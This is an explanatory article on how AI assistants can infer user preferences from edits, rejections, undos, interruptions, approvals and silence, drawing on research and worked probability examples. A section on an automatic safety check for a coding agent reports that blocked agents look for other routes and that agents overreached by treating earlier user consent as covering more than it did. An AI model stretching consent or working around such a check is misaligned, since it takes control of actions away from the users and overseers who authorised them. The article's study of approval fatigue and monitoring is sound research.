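# Learning user preferences from overrides, edits and undone actions in deployed AI assistants

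## What an assistant can learn from being corrected

An AI assistant that drafts messages, arranges meetings or writes code can learn what its user wants from the user's corrections. When the user rewrites, refuses or reverses some of its work, the assistant treats this as evidence of their preferences and adjusts what it does in similar situations. Such assistants are now usually built on large language models, which are systems trained to produce text, but researchers were already building mail and calendar programs that learned from corrections in the early 1990s.

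An assistant has access to one user's email and calendar. A client emails to request a meeting, and the assistant drafts a courteous four-paragraph reply and proposes Tuesday at 8:30. The same morning, it declines an invitation to a Thursday project review without asking the user, because the review overlaps with another calendar entry. The user cuts the reply to two sentences, rejects the proposed time and puts the review back in the calendar.

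| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Any act by which a user changes, refuses, stops or reverses what the assistant did or proposed | All three of the user's acts |
| Edit | A user's change to text or code the assistant produced | Cutting the reply to two sentences |
| Rejection | A user's refusal of a proposal before it takes effect | Turning down Tuesday at 8:30 |
| Override | A user's replacement or stopping of an assistant's decision, including an interruption while it works | Pressing "stop" while the assistant is still moving the week's other meetings |
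| Undo | The reversal of an action after it has taken effect | Restoring the Thursday review |
| Approval | Explicit consent to a proposed action, as distinct from saying nothing | Answering "yes" when the assistant asks whether to send the reply |
| Preference | What the user wants in a given kind of situation, which the assistant must infer | Short replies to clients, perhaps |
| Permission | What the assistant may do, which the user or an administrator grants and the assistant does not infer | Declining invitations without asking |
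| Scope | The range of situations to which a learned preference applies | This client, all clients, or all email |

If an assistant declines an invitation to a review and the user undoes it, the user's calendar is restored, but the organiser has already read that the user is not coming. Silence is weak evidence of approval, because a user who leaves a proposal untouched overnight may agree with it or may never have seen it. If the user has let fifty declined invitations stand, the assistant has good grounds for predicting which invitations the user would decline, but it still needs to be given permission to act on that preference.

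### Why developers turn to corrections

Most of the human feedback that shaped today's language models came from people whom a company paid to judge answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with feedback from about 40 contractors. The company chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote sample answers and compared the models' answers. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and a separate group whose judgments did not go into training agreed about 77% of the time. The paper describes this as high agreement for a complex task, which seems fair. But on roughly one comparison in four, two careful people with the same instructions preferred different answers, so an annotator's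 vote cannot settle which of those answers a particular user would have liked.

Corrections have two advantages. First, developers don't have to do anything extra to elicit them, because people edit a draft anyway before they use it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and adds that few users know how to write good prompts, so many will find it easier to fix the text than to explain to the assistant what was wrong with it. Second, the person correcting has a stake in the result, for example when a client will read the reply under the user's name.

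Users' stake in the result also has a drawback. Someone who wants to send an email stops editing when the text is good enough, whereas an annotator is told to judge the whole answer. Users also aren't screened, and no one asks several of them the same question. Corrections are cheap to collect and specific to the user, but they are noisier than annotations in ways the developer doesn't control.

One common measure of a correction's size is the edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counting in words, "I would be delighted to meet" becomes "Happy to meet" in four steps, one substitution and three deletions. Gao and colleagues count in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and give the assistant a cost in each round t of

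c(t) = Δ(y(t), y′(t)),

where y(t) is the assistant's text, y′(t) the user's final version and Δ the edit distance. The assistant's task is to make the sum of these costs as small as possible over the whole period of use. As a measure of effort this is reasonable. As a measure of importance it can fail badly, since changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" is a single substitution and may be the only one the user cares about.

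### Where the assistant can keep a lesson

A policy is the rule that maps a situation to the assistant's output. In a present-day assistant, it is a language model together with its prompt, the text the model receives. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which fine-tuning changes by training the model further on new examples. The simplest form of fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the user's final text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A developer might give one point for each accepted proposal and none for a rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and less preferred answers, without a separate model to compute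 a reward.

The lesson "short replies to clients" can end up in any of three places.

The lightest way for an assistant to learn from a correction is to keep a written note. It stores a sentence such as "keep replies to clients to two or three sentences" and adds it to the prompt whenever it writes to a client, without changing the model's weights. Gao and colleagues based their learning framework, PRELUDE, on this approach, partly because users can read and correct the notes. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that saves reusable fragments of a user's earlier prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. If a user often rejects a fragment in one situation, the system offers it less readily in similar situations.

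Putting a user's preference in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 test tasks from records of corrections in real sessions with coding agents, with 29 checks of whether an agent respected a preference its user had already stated. Without any record of the earlier corrections, agents running on six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks. They satisfied 42.5% with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves past corrections, and 55.0% with the complete list of rules in the prompt. The figure rose to 70.1% only when the researchers gave each rule explicit conditions and had software check the agent's behaviour against them. The set is small, and the researchers selected the tasks partly for repetition, so it may lean towards preferences that agents tend to break, but the gap between having a rule and following it is large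 enough that it would remain even if this bias were considerable.

The assistant can also use a separate model for each user, either a full copy or a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. What it learns then no longer depends on the model following a line of text. Gao and colleagues object that fine-tuning a model such as GPT-4 for millions of users would be very expensive, and that changing a model's weights after its pre-release safety tests can invalidate the results. Using small sets of extra weights reduces the expense but doesn't solve the safety problem.

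Finally, the developer can pool corrections from many users and train the model they all share. This suits lessons that nearly everyone would endorse, such as getting time zones right. It is much less suitable for a preference like the two-sentence reply, because another user's clients may expect four paragraphs. A mistaken lesson also reaches people who never made the correction. There is no settled method for the training, either. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several algorithms for learning from edits and concludes that none is always the right choice, though a simple combination did best in the two domains it tested.

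### Early systems

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes a setup similar to the running example. Two programs, a mail clerk and a calendar manager, watched a user work and stored each situation with the action the user took. When a new message or invitation arrived, the program found the most similar stored situations (five, for example), used them to predict an action, and computed a confidence level for the prediction. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the program suggested the action. If it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the program acted without asking and listed the action in a report.

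Users could correct the program in several ways. They could ignore a suggestion and do something else, which the program took as indirect feedback, or mark an entry in the report "don't do this action again". After a wrong suggestion, the calendar manager could also ask the user whether its ratings of people and topics were to blame, and adjust the ones the user identified. The confidence thresholds are the part of the design that remains most useful. The program inferred users' preferences, but users gave it permission to act by setting a threshold for each kind of action, and they could demand more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse.

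Maes and Kozierok's published results come from simulated users. Seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems and learned to make mostly correct predictions, with low confidence in nearly all of their mistakes. Maes and Kozierok expected learning to be slower with real people because they are less consistent. In a parallel project at Carnegie Mellon University, an assistant learned to predict the place, length and weekday of a user's meetings. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes this work.

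Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for software in which person and machine share the initiative. Several directly concern correction. Users should be able to stop an automated service easily, decline it with a natural gesture, and refine what the program produces. Wrong guesses should cause little trouble, and the program should keep learning by observation. Another principle is that the program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain, which spares users some of the work of undoing its mistakes.

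Horvitz worked these ideas out in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook that read an incoming email, estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something, and chose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Let a be what the user gains when the program acts and the user wanted it to, compared with its doing nothing. Let b be what the user loses when it acts and the user did not want it to. Acting is worthwhile on average when p·a exceeds (1 − p)·b, that is, when p lies above the threshold

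p* = b / (a + b).

In an invented example, if help is worth 0.4 and an unwanted calendar window carries a penalty of 0.1, the program should open the window whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 0.2. If the action is declining an invitation and a mistake carries a penalty of 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.6. Asking the user usually does less harm than a wrong action and less good than a right one, so it is the best choice at intermediate probabilities. LookOut users could specify the penalties or set the thresholds themselves.

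LookOut started from about 1,000 example messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and continued to learn in use. Users could edit the appointment it had inferred, but the continued learning that Horvitz describes relied on whether they opened the calendar soon after reading a message, and how long they took to do so. Microsoft's guidelines for AI products similarly call for learning from the user's actions over time and for feedback during ordinary use. They also call for a global control over what the system monitors and how it behaves.

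Robotics came to the subject by a more physical route. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. Conventional controllers treated the push as a disturbance, so the arm yielded and then drifted back up. In 2017 Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated it as information about what the robot should be doing. Their robot scores a path by adding up features such as height above the table, each multiplied by a weight θ that says how much the feature matters. The robot does not know the right weights. After a push it works out the path H that the person seems to intend, compares it with its own planned path R, and updates

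θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (Φ(H) − Φ(R)),

where Φ is the feature total along a path and α sets the size of the step. If the person's path runs lower, the weights shift in favour of low paths, and the robot replans the rest of the movement at once.

Ten people tried both kinds of robot on three tasks. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot. They also rated it higher for understanding what they wanted, with an average of 5.1 out of 7 compared with 1.7 for the other robot, but did not find it any more predictable. The result is clear but narrow. The researchers had chosen the correct behaviour, shown it to the participants beforehand and given the robot only two features to weigh, so the meaning of a push on the cup was almost unambiguous.

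### What a correction leaves open

A correction shows an assistant that something was wrong, but not what was wrong or for how long. When a user turns down an email assistant's suggestion of Tuesday at 8:30 for a meeting, the user may dislike early meetings, take a child to school until the end of term, or have a dentist's appointment that is missing from the calendar. The time may also be the middle of the night for the client, or the user may not want the meeting at all. The assistant sees the same rejection in every case, though the lesson might apply to all meetings indefinitely, to one client, for a few months, or only to that Tuesday.

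A correction also doesn't show what would have been right. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections of a robot by 120 people and concludes from each only that the person preferred the corrected movement to the one the robot was about to make. The corrected movement may have been just an acceptable recovery. Likewise, the user preferred the two-sentence reply to the four-paragraph one, but might have preferred three sentences to both. Wang also notes that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot was actually failing. This qualifies the premise of the robot work, restated in *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), that people step in on purpose because the robot is doing the task incorrectly. People no doubt step in on purpose, but they do so because they think at that moment that the robot is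 wrong, and they may be mistaken.

Stating a correction in words only partly settles how widely it applies. Zhou and colleagues study corrections written as sentences, such as a request to clean up temporary files before finishing, and find that some hold everywhere and others only within one project. Their system extracts each rule's scope, conditions and exceptions, and leaves the rule inactive while its meaning is unclear. An edit or an undo has no wording from which to extract these details. Caution also has a drawback, since an assistant that treats a lasting preference as a one-off makes the user correct it again. Treating a one-off as a lasting preference is harder to notice. If the assistant concludes from one dentist's appointment that the user never meets before ten, it will stop proposing early slots, and the user may never notice.

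Learning from corrections takes several steps. The developer first has to record the correction together with what the assistant had proposed and what it could see at the time, because the original draft is gone once the user overwrites it. The next step is to work out which explanations fit the correction and whether it is worth asking the user. It makes sense to store a lesson only after that, in a note or in the model's weights, along with the situations it applies to. The developer must also guard against lessons that are wrong or that treat a preference as permission, especially in the first weeks, when one unusual day may be most of the evidence. Finally, the developer has to test whether the user now makes fewer corrections, and whether that is because the assistant has improved or because the user has stopped checking.

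## What each kind of correction shows, and how to record it

Restoring a declined invitation is much better evidence of what a user wants than clicking "yes" on a permission prompt, though the assistant logs both. The table lists nine such signals. An innocent explanation is a reason the signal could occur even if the user doesn't have the preference it suggests. The weights are judgements, and they may need adjusting for email because the evidence behind them comes mostly from coding tools.

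| Signal | What it supports | Usual innocent explanations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The changed part was not good enough to use as it stood | The user had new information, or was adapting the text to one recipient | High for the part that changed, low for the rest |
| Rejection | The user did not want this proposal now | The user wanted no proposal at that moment | Medium, but low where users reject most proposals |
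| Interruption | The user wanted the work to stop or change course | The assistant was slow, or had already done enough | Medium, once the user's next step is known |
| Quick undo | The action was unwelcome | A slip of the mouse, or a wish to check the earlier state | High |
| Late reversal | The result no longer suits the user | Plans changed, or someone else asked for the change | Low to medium |
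| Redoing the task by hand | The user wanted the task done, but with a different result | The user knew something the assistant could not see | High where the two results clearly differ |
| Complaint in the next message | The fault that the user names | The task moved on, or something other than the assistant failed | High |
| Approval | The user allowed this action, this time | Habit or haste | Low, and lower still after many prompts |
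| Silence | Very little | The user never saw the action, or did not think it worth the trouble | Near zero unless the user demonstrably looked |

### Edits, complaints and rejections

Direct edits are easy to record, but they can be a small part of the evidence. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, assistants that write and run code over many steps. Of the code the agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a version saved to the project's history. Users left out another 29.8%, and the agents overwrote about 8%, typically because the user had told them to redo it. Users rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. An assistant that learned only from those rewrites would have missed nearly all the code these users rejected. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because these developers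 were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions, and people probably fix emails by hand more often than code.

Users pushed back in conversation in 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the work that follows it. Baumann and colleagues count correcting the agent, rejecting its work and reporting a failure as pushback. A language model assigned the labels after reading the conversation up to each message, and the researchers chose that model by comparing its labels with those of human experts.

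The earlier conversation matters because a complaint and an ordinary next request can look alike. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions and records what led the user to ask for each thing they wanted. The user may have been waiting for other work to finish, run into a failing test, or just learned something from the agent. Requests like these are a normal part of the task and don't imply that the agent did anything wrong. If the user of an email assistant writes "now tell Anna as well", the first email may have been exactly right. *SWE-WhatIf* also describes a user who objects because the agent committed a change too early. The objection would make no sense if the agent had waited, so a complaint is of little use without a record of the action that provoked it.

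A rejection is less informative when users reject most suggestions anyway. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites earlier work on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw. At that rate, one more rejection is weak evidence that a suggestion was worse than usual. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives two plausible reasons for a rejection, which often overlap. The suggestion may have been poor, or the user may not have wanted one just then. The paper adds that a rejected suggestion can still help, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name. If an email assistant offers Tuesday at 8:30 while the user is writing something else, the user may dismiss it without reading the time. A user who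 picks Thursday from a list that also offers Tuesday has at least compared the two.

### Undos and late reversals

Acceptance can also be temporary. Ansible Lightspeed suggests code for automating IT systems. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. The rate was 49.1% when accepted suggestions that users later deleted or substantially rewrote were no longer counted as accepted. About a quarter of the acceptances therefore did not last, but a log that ended at acceptance would have recorded them all as successes. Some developers include whether accepted suggestions last in the training reward.

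The delay before an undo helps distinguish a reaction to the assistant from a reaction to later events. A user who restores the Thursday review within a minute is almost certainly objecting to the assistant's decision to decline it. A user who restores it on Wednesday may have heard that the agenda has changed. The delay should be measured from when the user first saw the action. If the assistant declines the invitation at 6 a.m., and the user opens the calendar at 9 a.m. and restores the review at once, the undo counts as quick.

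When users redo a task by hand, the assistant may not register a correction. For example, they might ignore a draft reply and write their own in a new message, leaving the draft unchanged. To catch this, the developer has to compare what the user sent with what the assistant proposed. As with an edit, the developer then has two complete versions, but a text written from scratch differs from the draft in many ways the user never thought about. A different date or recipient is good evidence of a correction, while different adjectives are much weaker evidence.

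### Interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large study of how people interrupt its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also let every action run without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions among those who had reached 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% among newer users.

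Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop one, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, as the company acknowledges, and the product's default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. A long turn also gives the user more time to interrupt. So a rising interruption rate does not show that an assistant is getting worse, and comparing two users' rates is misleading unless the log also records how each user was supervising the assistant. In SWE-chat, 4.5% of turns were interrupted, which is close to Anthropic's lower figure, though about 69% of the SWE-chat data also comes from Claude Code.

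The reasons for interrupting vary a good deal. Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and group the causes:

| Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue on their own | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% |

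Even the largest group includes both interruptions over the agent's mistakes and interruptions over facts it could not have known. The last three rows, 19% of interruptions, do not imply that the agent made a mistake. The groups are not exhaustive, and the shares depend on the model's guesses, which the researchers could not check against the underlying sessions because of privacy constraints. An assistant should store each interruption with the user's next message or action, and should not assign a cause until it has more evidence.

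### Approvals

By default, Claude Code asked users for permission before running a command. It can also present a plan for a larger piece of work for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans. The 97% could mean that nearly all the commands were fine or that users had stopped reading the prompts, and it is impossible to tell which from the approval rate alone.

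Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention when people must approve many requests is called approval fatigue.

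A rough calculation shows how little such an approval is worth. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, that people approve 97% of harmless commands, and that they approve 86.4% of dangerous ones, as the testers did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved command is dangerous is

(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9%.

The approval has lowered the probability from 1% to 0.9%. With the late-session figure of 5% caught, it falls only to 0.98%. A refusal is far more informative, because the same calculation for a refused command gives

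(0.01 × 0.136) / (0.01 × 0.136 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 4.4%.

These results combine paid testers with ordinary users, so the exact numbers mean little. The imbalance exists because people approve almost everything, and it would remain even if the true rates were somewhat different.

The company that produced these figures published them to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Knowing that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, may also have made them more careful. I would not expect 13.6% to apply to people approving emails to their own clients. The contrast between prompts and plans is more reliable because it comes from real use. It suggests that people exercise judgement when a request gives them something substantial to judge, so an approved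 plan deserves more weight than an approved command.

If the user approves sending a reply, the assistant may send it, however little attention the user paid. But if the user hastily approves a four-paragraph reply, the assistant should not conclude that the user likes replies of that length.

### When an automatic check replaces the user

Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate model to review actions before they run. In October 2026 the company announced that the same approach would become the default in most of its Claude apps. In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. On these figures, auto mode is clearly safer than relying on people who click through prompts, but it removes a source of evidence about what users want.

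When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A block is a judgement about risk, so a developer who logs it as the user's rejection will teach the assistant to treat the check's rules as the user's preferences. Passing the check doesn't show that the user approves of an action either. A check on an email assistant might stop it from sending a contract to a stranger, but would let it schedule 8:30 meetings even if the user dislikes them.

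Most approvals carry so little information that developers lose little without them. Refusals made up only 3% of the answers to permission prompts, but they matter more, and developers need them to test the check itself. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, drawn from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent to more than it covered. If users see fewer prompts, they will produce fewer of these cases, and the developer will have to rely more on interruptions, undos and complaints.

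### Silence

An assistant that acts without asking also gets no response from its user to much of what it does. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and can then join debates on its own schedule, so the user may not know that a given debate took place. Users can revise anything their agent has written, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only 8 had ever revised one.

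The other 83 were probably not all satisfied. In one debate, the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own opened with the same phrase, although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes on their users. The users who did complain had specific objections. One wanted AI described as "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure, and another could not understand the agent's expert prose. In a third case, the agent conceded a user's point in its rewrite but kept the conclusion the user was disputing, and the user gave up without saving anything. If only final versions were recorded, that user would appear satisfied.

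The evidence is thin. The closer analysis of user responses covered 48 actions by 13 people over 22 days, and an email asking users to review their agents' work prompted some of these actions. Low and colleagues also point out that the site cannot tell whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind. They suggest asking users when they make a revision, with choices such as "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". An email assistant could offer the same choices when a user reverses something days later, when the reason is most ambiguous.

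The lack of a correction tells us a little more when the user has clearly read the output. Someone who rewrites the third sentence of a draft and then sends the draft has probably read the first two sentences, so leaving them unchanged is weak evidence that they were acceptable.

### What to log

These distinctions are only possible if the assistant records enough at the time. For each proposal or action, the log should contain:

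- The proposal exactly as the assistant made it, with the model version and any stored notes that were in the prompt. Without the notes, a developer cannot later tell whether the user was correcting the model or an outdated lesson.
- The alternatives on the screen, in order, and the probability with which the assistant would have shown each one. Nobody can reliably reconstruct that probability afterwards.
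- The context, meaning what the assistant could see when it acted: the client's message, the user's request and the state of the calendar. A link to the calendar is not enough, because its entries change.
- Who acted. The user, a colleague with access to the calendar, the meeting's organiser and an automatic check can all make an entry disappear, and only the user's own act is evidence of the user's preference.
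- Which part changed, with both versions. "The user edited the reply" is much less useful than "the user changed the day and left the wording alone".
- The time of the action, the time the user first saw it and the time of any reversal.
- Whether the user saw the action at all, and how. Opening the message is better evidence than receiving a notification.
- What the user did next, including any message to the assistant and any work they did by hand.

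A log like this contains other people's emails as well as the user's. To keep less of this data, a developer can store only a category, such as "changed the time", but then has to trust whatever assigned the category, as Anthropic had to in its study of interruptions.

### Proposals the user never saw

Even a complete log can miss some preferences, because users can only accept or reject what the assistant shows them. If it always proposes mornings, the log will fill with accepted mornings and contain nothing about afternoons. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) describes the resulting error in recommendation systems, called exposure bias, in which the system treats items it never showed as items the user did not want. An assistant that makes this mistake will keep proposing mornings and collect more evidence in their favour.

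One remedy is to give more weight to answers about options that the assistant rarely shows. Suppose it handles 200 meeting requests and offers one time for each, chosen at random. It offers an early-afternoon slot with probability 0.9 and a late-afternoon slot with probability 0.1, which gives 180 early offers and 20 late ones. The user accepts 45 of the early slots and 10 of the late ones. The raw counts favour early afternoon by more than four to one. Now divide each acceptance by the probability that the assistant would show that option:

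early afternoon: 45 × (1 / 0.9) = 50

late afternoon: 10 × (1 / 0.1) = 100

The assistant offers a late slot on 10% of requests, so each accepted late slot gets a weight of 10 to stand for ten requests. Each weighted total estimates how many of the 200 requests would have ended in acceptance if the assistant had always offered that kind of slot. The user seems to prefer late afternoon by two to one.

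The method comes from causal inference, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) developed it for clicks on search results. People are more likely to look at the top of a results page than further down, so a result that wasn't clicked may still be relevant. The method uses only the clicks and divides each one by the probability that the user looked at that position. In the paper's simulations, the tenth result had a 10% chance of being seen, so a click on it counted ten times as much as a click on the first.

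Joachims and colleagues estimated these probabilities in a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one from a randomly chosen position among the first 21, then compared how often people clicked the original top result in its new position and at the top. A ranking trained on three weeks of reweighted clicks did significantly better than the hand-tuned ranking already in use. For an email assistant, the relevant probability is the chance that the assistant lists an option and the user sees it. If the assistant lists Friday in half of its proposals, and the user reads that far down the list one time in five, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the weight is again 10.

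Weighting cannot correct for an option that the assistant never shows, because the probability of showing it is zero. An assistant that has stopped proposing early meetings will learn nothing more about them unless it occasionally offers one. The probabilities must also account for the circumstances of each offer. If the assistant offered late slots only to clients in another time zone, the ten acceptances show little about late meetings with anyone else.

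Small samples are a more practical problem. A single acceptance of an option that had a 1% chance of being seen counts as 100, so one odd day can outweigh months of ordinary ones. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the unweighted method beat the weighted one when there were few clicks. They reduced the problem by setting a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.05, no answer can count for more than 20, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The minimum overestimates small probabilities, which is the safer error because they found that overestimating was tolerable and underestimating could do harm.

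One user will rarely make enough corrections for this method, except on frequent choices such as meeting times, so it works better with data pooled across users. It also requires some randomness in what the assistant shows. Shuffling three acceptable meeting times barely affects the user, but declining an invitation at random to see whether the user objects would be a poor way to collect data.

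## Working out why the user intervened

When the user puts the Thursday review back in the calendar after the assistant declined it, the assistant can be fairly sure that the user didn't want it declined. The assistant needs to know why the user restored it to decide what, if anything, to do differently next week.

| Cause of the undo | In the example | What the assistant should change | Evidence for it |
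|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The clashing entry was a colleague's holiday | How it reads the calendar | Its recorded reason for declining was false |
| Wrong taste | The user would rather attend the review and miss the other meeting | Its estimate of the user's preferences | The user makes similar choices on other days |
| Wrong timing | The user wanted to speak to the organiser before declining | When it acts | The user declines the review later |
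| Changed circumstances | Someone cancelled the other meeting afterwards | Nothing | The calendar changed between the action and the undo |
| Change of mind | The user had asked the assistant to decline, then reconsidered | It should drop the earlier request | The undo contradicts something the user said |
| Slip of the hand | The user meant to restore a different entry | Nothing | The user reverses the undo within seconds |

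If the assistant logged the information it had when it acted, it can check, without asking the user, whether it made a factual error or circumstances changed. Misjudging the user's taste and acting at the wrong time look the same when the user intervenes, and only what the user does later can distinguish them.

A change of mind is hard to handle because the earlier request was genuine and is still in the assistant's records. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises the request. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more withdrawn information. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit list of the requirements that still applied raised the average from 0.367 to 0.467. An assistant that records the new wish without removing the old one is therefore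 likely to keep acting on both.

Even when users correct an assistant in words, they may not give the reason. For *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from the SWE-chat coding sessions and found that in 135 of them the user pointed out a problem without saying what they wanted instead. Their system therefore reads each correction together with the results before and after it. In their illustration, a user reads a draft script for a product review and asks how the hair styler helps on busy mornings. The agent's revision explains that drying and styling in one go saves a step, and from the difference between the drafts the system infers that the user wants features connected to a daily routine.

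The revision is the agent's guess at what the user meant, so it is good evidence only if the user accepts it. Liu and colleagues report better results than with several other ways of storing experience, but the simulated users in their learning phase had access to the criteria for a good result, and real users may have much vaguer reasons for intervening.

### A correction as a noisy choice

Where the log doesn't settle the cause, the assistant can compare how well each possible preference predicts what the user did. This requires a model of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one model covers many kinds of feedback to robots, including pushes, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. The person picks from a set of options, and the better an option's result, the more likely they are to pick it:

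P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. The symbols mean the following:

- C is the set of options the user had, such as restoring the review or leaving it declined.
- c* is the option the user chose.
- ψ, the grounding function, translates an option into the course of events it leads to. Jeon and colleagues call this a trajectory and write it ξ. For "restore", ξ is a Thursday on which the user attends the review.
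- r gives each course of events a number for how good it is under one hypothesis about the user's preferences. The assistant does not know the true r and is trying to infer it.
- β says how reliably the user picks the better option.

If an option could lead to several courses of events, the formula uses the average of r over them.

Suppose restoring the review is worth 2 points more to the user than leaving it declined. With β = 0, the user chooses at random and restores it half the time. The probability of restoring it rises to 73% with β = 0.5, 88% with β = 1 and 98% with β = 2. It approaches 100% as β grows without limit.

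Bayes' rule then turns the model round, from predicting choices to inferring preferences:

P(r | c*) = P(c* | r, C) · P(r) / Z.

P(r) is the prior, the probability the assistant gave to the hypothesis before the correction. P(r | c*) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. Z is the number that makes the posteriors add up to 1.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Many patterns of choice fall short of the best option by the same average amount ε, and the exponential one adds the least further information (it has the highest entropy). A larger ε gives a smaller β. This derivation makes the formula a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

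Identifying the options the user chose between is the least obvious part of the recipe. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so Jeon and colleagues compare the robot stopping where it is with the robot finishing its planned movement. The off-switch game, an earlier model, included the same choice for a single action. If the user presses "stop" while the assistant is moving the week's meetings, they are choosing between a half-rearranged calendar and a fully rearranged one. Stopping implies that they preferred the half-rearranged calendar to the fully rearranged one, but not that they wanted the original back.

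Several of the model's assumptions don't fit corrections to an email assistant well. The assistant has to know which options the user considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong preferences. If the user never thought of sending a colleague to the review, restoring the review doesn't show that they would rather go in person. The basic formula also ignores effort. A user who mildly prefers the review may not bother to restore it, although a developer can account for this by subtracting the effort from r.

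The assistant combines several corrections by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if the corrections are independent given the user's preferences. If an irritated user restores three meetings within a minute, those corrections are closer to a single choice than to three independent ones.

Independence also fails when the user can choose between kinds of correction, because the choice itself is informative. Jeon and colleagues call this choice meta-choice and tested it in a simulation where a person could redirect or switch off a robot crossing a grid with patches of lava. When every available redirection led through lava, the person switched the robot off, and a robot that took account of the rejected alternative became more confident that lava was bad. But when the person picked the kind of correction at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate drew clearly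 worse conclusions. Similarly, a user who clicks "restore" when they could have written "never decline this organiser's meetings" probably meant the correction to apply only once. This inference holds only if the user knew they could write such an instruction, and many users won't know.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, provide some direct evidence on how well the noisy-choice model describes when people intervene. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm putting shapes into matching holes. They trained one predictor on seven features of the robot's motion and another on a single feature derived from the model. The seven-feature predictor was consistently better at predicting whether and when people would intervene. However, the single feature measured only the efficiency of the robot's path, so the result is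 stronger evidence against that narrow definition of r than against the exponential formula.

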